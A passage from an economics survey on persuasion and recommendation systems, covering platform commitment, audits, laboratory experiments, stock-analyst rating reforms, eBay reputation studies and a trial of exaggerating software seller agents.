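| Chance that the platform finds out a film is good | 8 percent | 13 percent |
| Later viewers' average gain | 0.042 | 0.067 |

Spam raises the total gain if there are more than about 1.7 later viewers for each early one. In the full model, where viewers arrive continuously, the platform starts with very little spam, because it has had no time to learn anything and a recommendation would not be credible. It increases spam as good news becomes more likely to have arrived, then stops once the lack of news has made it pessimistic about the film.

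### How much these systems ask users to believe

Users cannot tell whether a recommendation is genuine or a test, so they have to trust the platform to limit its tests. Kremer and colleagues assume that users know the policy and take it as given. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) makes the assumption explicit, stating that users see the platform commit to its policy and that the platform cannot deviate from it. According to *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026), users in Kremer and colleagues' model must also know the prior and their place in the queue, and believe that earlier users followed the advice.

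Even a well-intentioned platform needs the commitment. Suppose there are ten later viewers for each early one, and early viewers trust the platform. If the platform recommended an unproven film to every early viewer, each of them would lose 1/6 on average, but each later viewer's average gain would rise to 1/6. A platform that wanted the greatest total benefit would do this. Early viewers who foresaw it would ignore the recommendations, and the platform would learn nothing from these viewers.

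If the platform does keep to its policy, users who arrive one at a time are no worse off on average for following its recommendations, as with any persuasive advice. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) notes that when several users choose at once and affect one another's payoffs, as drivers do on a congested road, the platform can leave them worse off than they would have been without it.

Che and Hörner argue that real platforms can make the commitment credible. A platform with many titles can limit how many it recommends, and users can ignore its recommendations if it exceeds the limit. Technology can also impose a limit. The music service Pandora had experts classify songs by hand, which took about 20 minutes each and restricted how many songs it could recommend. But users can't tell from the number of recommendations whether the platform picked the right titles. They learn more from the share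 of recommended films that turn out to be good, which should be about half under the policy in the table and a third if the platform recommends everything.

### What could keep the platform honest

The simplest answer is that honesty is in a platform's long-term interest. Kremer and colleagues say that the travel site TripAdvisor earns its money from advertising and so needs many visitors. It attracts them by serving the average user well, which makes its goal close to that of a benevolent planner. They add that the navigation app Waze sometimes sends drivers down a route because it lacks information about that route, but must limit how often it does this or drivers will stop using it. Che and Hörner make a similar argument for subscription services. They accept that a platform paid by advertisers may recommend too much, but expect the risk of losing users to restrain it.

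The running example suggests that this argument is much stronger for subscriptions than for commissions. Customers gain 1/3 per good from an honest seller and nothing under the 2/3 scheme, so a platform funded by subscriptions could charge them up to 1/3 per good if sellers are honest and nothing under the scheme. A platform that takes a tenth of sellers' earnings gets 0.033 per good if sellers are honest and 0.067 under the scheme. In the long run, it benefits from stopping exaggeration only at the point where customers would leave.

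Competition could make a commission-based platform more careful. In the market with the 0.2 commission, ending all mislabelling costs the platform only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it would earn more overall if accurate labels drew enough buyers from a rival to increase its own number by slightly more than 2 percent. But buyers can respond only if they can tell which platform's labels are more accurate, and a rival with inflated ratings may just look as if it has better sellers.

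Competition also has two drawbacks in these models. A second platform gives suspended sellers another place to sell, which raises ū and weakens the threat of suspension unless the platforms share their records. Competition may also lower commissions, and in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model high commissions push a platform towards accuracy. They leave competition between platforms to future work, so its overall effect in their model is unknown.

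An outside audit seems the better remedy for a marketplace that depends on commissions, because an auditor can measure how often recommended goods are of low quality, which a single customer can't do. Suppose a platform says that its sellers keep to the 2/3 scheme, and an auditor buys 100 recommended goods. If the claim is true, about 50 should be of low quality, give or take 5. If the platform instead lets sellers recommend everything, about 67 will be. The auditor doesn't need to inspect the software or check any coin toss.

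Test purchases work less well for films, where quality is partly a matter of taste, and they cannot reveal which seller's bad reviews the platform has deleted. To detect deletions, the auditor needs the original reviews, which the platform holds. An auditor whom the platform chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. But the auditor earns nothing from an extra sale, so a fixed fee and a penalty for false reports could remove most of the temptation. The platform's temptation is harder to remove because it grows with every sale.

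## Evidence from laboratories, markets and automated agents

Researchers have tested parts of this theory on students, stock analysts, online sellers and software agents. The laboratory results are the easiest to interpret because an experimenter can control how binding a promise is, while in real markets several things usually change at once.

### Promises that bind some of the time

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment with the same odds as the running example. The receiver guesses the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of one red and two blue balls. She earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a high-quality good, and a guess of red to a purchase.

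The sender first announces a rule that gives the probability of each message for each colour. The sender then sees the ball and can secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with a probability that both sides know (0.2, 0.8 or 1), and otherwise from the revised rule. In half of the treatments, the sender can send any message. In the other half, messages are verifiable, so the sender cannot call a blue ball red or a red ball blue, but can send a neutral message.

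In theory, commitment should make unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less informative. When messages are unverifiable, a sender who is free to depart from the announced rule sends uninformative ones, so the receiver can learn something only if the rule is likely enough to bind. When messages are verifiable, a free sender proves that a red ball is red, and the receiver infers that a ball without proof is blue, so she learns the color either way. If the rule binds, the sender can do better by committing to send the neutral message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. That message leaves the receiver's belief that the ball is red at 1/2, as a "buy" does under the 2/3 scheme. With full commitment, she should therefore learn the same amount whether or not messages are verifiable.

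The participants, 384 New York University undergraduates, played 25 rounds with partners who changed at random. The experimenters measured informativeness by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. This correlation is 0 for babbling, 1 for honesty and 0.5 for the 2/3 scheme. The table gives averages for the last ten rounds, taken from the 2019 working paper by Fréchette and colleagues.

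| Probability that the rule binds | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both effects went in the predicted direction, but the rise was 68 percent of the predicted size and the fall only 26 percent. When messages were unverifiable, they were almost equally informative whether the rule bound the sender always or four times in five. This result agrees with the theory of weak institutions, in which the sender makes up for a slightly unreliable rule by announcing a stricter one.

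Senders also cheated when they could revise their announced rules. When an unverifiable rule bound four times in five, the announced rules had an average informativeness of 0.43 and the revisions only 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they responded strongly to an announced rule that was certain to bind and much less to one that bound one time in five.

Some senders did not use their commitment and announced the rule that would be best if nothing bound them. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders commitment-blind. They announced "red" for every ball when messages were unverifiable, which made the message worthless, and revealed every ball's colour when messages were verifiable. When the rule bound four times in five, 30 percent of strategies were commitment-blind in the unverifiable version and 33 percent in the verifiable one, while 46 and 23 percent, respectively, were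 close to the theory's prediction.

Commitment blindness would explain why senders revealed too little in one version and too much in the other, whereas a dislike of lying should make them more informative in both. The percentages are rough because they come from an algorithm that sorted the strategies into four groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups.

Receivers did not follow Bayes' rule exactly either. Most guessed red once the evidence passed a threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person. Against these receivers, a sender with full commitment and unverifiable messages would have earned most from a rule with an informativeness of 0.60, calling about 37 percent of blue balls red instead of half. The sender would have earned less by being honest, and less still by babbling. The result supports the advice to leave customers a margin instead of using the exact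 2/3 scheme.

The experiment supports the view that an imperfect institution can achieve much of what full commitment does, provided the sender understands how to use it. It also strengthens the case for claims that receivers can verify, because under full commitment verifiable messages were more than twice as informative as unverifiable ones, although the theory predicts no difference. But receivers saw the announced rule and knew how often it bound the sender, which real customers rarely do. Random pairing also gave senders no chance to build a reputation.

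### Other laboratory tests

Earlier experiments on cheap talk, which Fréchette and colleagues review, found less babbling than the theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's 2006 experiment, senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. In Fréchette and colleagues' own experiment, unverifiable messages carried a little information even when the urn rule was binding only one time in five. A Bayesian receiver's belief in red would have averaged 0.41 when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue, a difference rarely large enough to change her guess.

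In experiments with verifiable messages and no commitment, senders usually reveal too little. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing, so senders could safely hide bad news. Receivers were too trusting in both kinds of experiment. Sellers can exploit overly trusting customers in ways that the theory of rational receivers rules out, which strengthens the case for laws against deception.

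Three other tests of Bayesian persuasion made the task simpler, and in two of them senders came close to what the theory predicts. Nguyen let senders choose from a few ready-made schemes, and many chose well given how receivers behaved. In an experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, senders were close to the predicted strategy on average, and gained more from receivers by controlling information than by offering money. Au and Li had senders choose the receiver's beliefs directly, so that the receiver had nothing to calculate, but still found behaviour that the standard theory does not explain. Some commitment blindness may therefore come from the difficulty of designing a scheme, which would be a smaller problem for a large platform than for a student.

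### Brokers who had to publish their ratings

In the late 1990s, US stock analysts issued far more "buy" ratings than "sell" ratings. Many worked for firms that also hoped to win banking business from the companies they rated. Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry self-regulatory body, came into force in July 2002 and required every research report to state what percentages of the firm's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell".

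Best and Quigley, citing Barber and colleagues (2006) and Kadan and colleagues, write that "buy" ratings then fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total and that prices responded more to them. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) summarises a study by Barber and colleagues of 438,000 recommendations by 463 firms.

| Date | "Buy" ratings | "Sell" ratings |
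|---|---|---|
| Peak, in 2000 | 74 percent | 2 percent |
| Mid-2002, when the rule took effect | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| End of 2002 | 45 percent | 14 percent |
| June 2003 | 42 percent | 17 percent |

The figures of 60 and 42 percent are therefore correct, but they are a year apart, and nearly half the fall from the peak came before the rule. Reuven Lehavy, one of the researchers, attributed part of the fall to the weak economy and the declining stock market, but thought the rule also played an important role.

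The claim about prices is true of "buy" ratings but not of ratings in general. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative after the reforms. The US Government Accountability Office's review of ten studies, *Securities Research* (2012), includes four that tested whether changes in recommendations also became more informative. One found a stronger market reaction. The other three, including the study by Kadan and colleagues, found the changes less informative or no more informative than before. These findings are compatible because "buy" ratings can become more informative as they become rarer, while "hold" and "sell" ratings become less informative as they become common.

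### What else changed in 2002

The effect of publishing the percentages is hard to separate from the effects of other reforms. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, explains that Rule 2711 also banned paying analysts for specific banking deals and restricted their contact with bankers. The New York Stock Exchange introduced an almost identical rule on the same day. In the Global Settlement with regulators, ten of the largest firms then agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and physically separate their analysts from their bankers.

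The ten large firms in the settlement changed much more than the others. Madureira found hardly any difference between the two groups before the reforms, but afterwards the settlement firms were twice as likely to give a stock a pessimistic rating. Publication alone cannot explain this gap, because all the firms had to publish their percentages. The settlement's penalties, its publicity and the threat of further legal action are more likely causes.

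Part of the change was only in the labels. Before the reforms, firms often rated a stock "hold" when they thought investors should sell it, and the market treated "hold" as bad news. After eight of the ten large firms introduced new rating systems, the market no longer reacted badly to their "hold" ratings. Investors who already understood the old ratings learned little from the relabeling, just as renaming a message does not change what a Bayesian customer believes.

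There is also evidence that analysts became less biased. Before the reforms, the odds that a new rating was optimistic were 50 percent higher if the analyst's firm had handled a share issue for the company. Madureira found that this effect largely disappeared afterwards. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Wang and Kadan's earlier version of the study by Kadan and colleagues, reached a similar result, but found that analysts with such ties were still especially reluctant to give pessimistic ratings. This suggests that the reforms worked at least partly by reducing what analysts stood to gain from a favourable rating, not only by improving the record.

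GAO reports that between 2005 and 2010 inspectors found breaches of the research rules, most of them minor, in 309 of 791 examinations. At one firm in the settlement, the system for blocking electronic messages between analysts and bankers had failed for nearly nine months. Firms therefore seem to have followed the rules most of the time, though inspectors may have missed some breaches.

### Whether investors understood the ratings

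Researchers disagree about how well investors allowed for the bias. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?*, concluded from prices and trading volumes that investors as a whole recognised analysts' conflicts of interest and discounted their opinions properly, even during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. Madureira found that investors discounted the opinions only partly. Even if prices were right on average, some investors may have lost money. GAO cites a study in which De Franco, Lu and Vasvari found signs that biased recommendations transferred wealth from individual investors to institutions.

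The published percentages were informative at first. Barber and colleagues found that "buy" recommendations from the firms with the smallest share of "buy" ratings outperformed those from the firms with the largest share by an average of half a percentage point a month. Investors applying Bayes' rule would expect this if the firms rated similar companies, because a firm that recommends a smaller share of them can be more selective.

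In *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, Chen and Chen (2013) studied 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011 and found that the share of "buy" ratings rose again. By then, a high share seemed mainly to reflect a firm's choice to cover better companies. A better sign of bias was the percentage of companies in a firm's "buy" category that were its banking clients, which the rule also required firms to publish. They found that investors did not fully understand either figure.

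Best and Quigley regard the fall in "buy" ratings as broadly in line with their model. The evidence is consistent with their view but does not establish it, because the reforms also changed analysts' incentives. The later rise illustrates why message counts are a weak record, since the count alone does not show whether analysts were exaggerating or choosing better companies.

### What a reputation is worth on eBay

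In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues isolated the value of an online seller's reputation. An established eBay dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more when they saw the established name. In a second experiment, one or two negative reviews did not change what buyers would pay a fairly new seller.

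The premium supports the reputation view because it gives a seller something to lose by cheating. The second result is hard to reconcile with models in which a bad review hurts the seller enough to deter lying. Both results come from one dealer selling one kind of cheap good, so the amounts may not apply to other sellers or goods.

A seller with a good rating may still make inaccurate claims. In another 2006 study, Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato bought ungraded baseball cards on eBay and had experts grade them. Some buyers paid more for cards with implausibly glowing descriptions, but these cards were no better than others, and fraud was more common among them. Sellers with good ratings were less likely to cheat buyers outright, but the cards they delivered were no better than other sellers' cards. This is probably because buyers can easily report a card that never arrives but have trouble judging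 a card's exact condition, so ratings deter only the lies that buyers can detect.

### A randomised trial in a competition for agents

In August 2026, Galat and Rizoiu tested exaggeration by varying it at random (*How Far Can an Agent Push?*). They entered software agents in GLEE, a competition in which agents play economic games against a changing pool of other agents and people. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends items to a buyer over 20 rounds. Four of their agents recommended every high-quality item and a percentage of low-quality ones, drawn at random for each game from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They chose the main tests and when to stop collecting data before they looked at any results, and analysed 6,425 games.

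They divided the games according to whether a rational buyer should follow a seller who recommends everything. The calculation uses the persuasiveness condition, but a low-quality item in this game is worth nothing, so a buyer who is misled loses the whole price. Let p be the probability of high quality, v the value of a high-quality item and c the price. If the seller recommends a share q of low-quality items, following the advice is worthwhile when

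p × (v − c) ≥ (1 − p) × q × c.

Solving for q gives the obedience threshold:

s = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (v/c − 1).

The buyer should follow the advice as long as q is no higher than s. If the prior, the price and the value of a high-quality good are the same as in the running example, s would be 1/4 instead of 1/2, because the buyer loses 2 instead of 1 on a worthless good.

If s is at least 1, the buyer should follow a seller who recommends everything. But s is at least 1 only when pv is at least c, and a rational buyer would then buy every item without any advice, so the seller in these games does not need to persuade anyone. An honest seller sells less because she tells the buyer which items to refuse.

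In the 678 games compared, sellers sold 80.7 percent of items when they recommended everything and 61.3 percent when they were honest, a gain of 19.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 14.7 to 24.1). The gain was 52 percent of what the seller would have achieved with Bayesian buyers.

The games with s below 1 are closer to the running example because the buyer has a reason to refuse. In these games, recommending everything lowered sales by 0.067. The theory also predicts a drop, but a larger one, because Bayesian buyers would have stopped buying altogether. Many buyers evidently kept following recommendations that were not worth following.

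Galat and Rizoiu also studied games with s between 1 and 2, where buyers should obey but have less to gain by it. In three such comparisons, recommending everything lowered sales by between 0.07 and 0.13, whereas it raised sales in games with s above 2. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it again suggests that a seller needs to leave buyers more than a minimal gain from obeying.

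Buyers also became more cautious with experience. When the seller recommended everything, purchases started at 78 percent in the first round and fell to the honest seller's level of 46 percent by the sixth. These rates appear to combine the different kinds of game. Between the early and late rounds, purchases fell by 0.123 more than with an honest seller. This fits the models in which receivers learn from outcomes and lying reduces a sender's credibility. The gain from recommending everything might therefore be smaller in a longer game.

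The wording of the recommendation made no clear difference. Buyers responded about equally to a standard sentence and a bare yes or no, and persuasive rhetoric was, if anything, slightly less effective.

The trial's results are limited because the same opponents could appear in many games, which the statistical analysis treats as separate, and because the pool of opponents changed from hour to hour. The published results also do not separate people from software, so they may be a better guide to how current software agents respond to exaggeration than to how human customers do. Galat and Rizoiu used the results to design a new selling policy, which beat their existing one by only 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero.

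### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a full record with a coarse one for the same senders. Best and Quigley predict that when reviews are sometimes wrong, a seller will earn much more with the coarse record. The brokerage rule cannot test this prediction, because it applied to every firm at once and the message counts published under it were not checked against outcomes.

An experimenter could adapt the urn game by keeping each sender for many rounds, pairing them with a new receiver each time, and assigning senders at random to one of the two records. A coarse rating works best when it rests on a long test, such as the 10,000 goods in the earlier example, but a student can play perhaps a hundred rounds. Software agents could play 10,000, but they might not behave like human customers. A large marketplace could run the comparison with real buyers by showing full histories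 for some sellers and a coarse rating for others.
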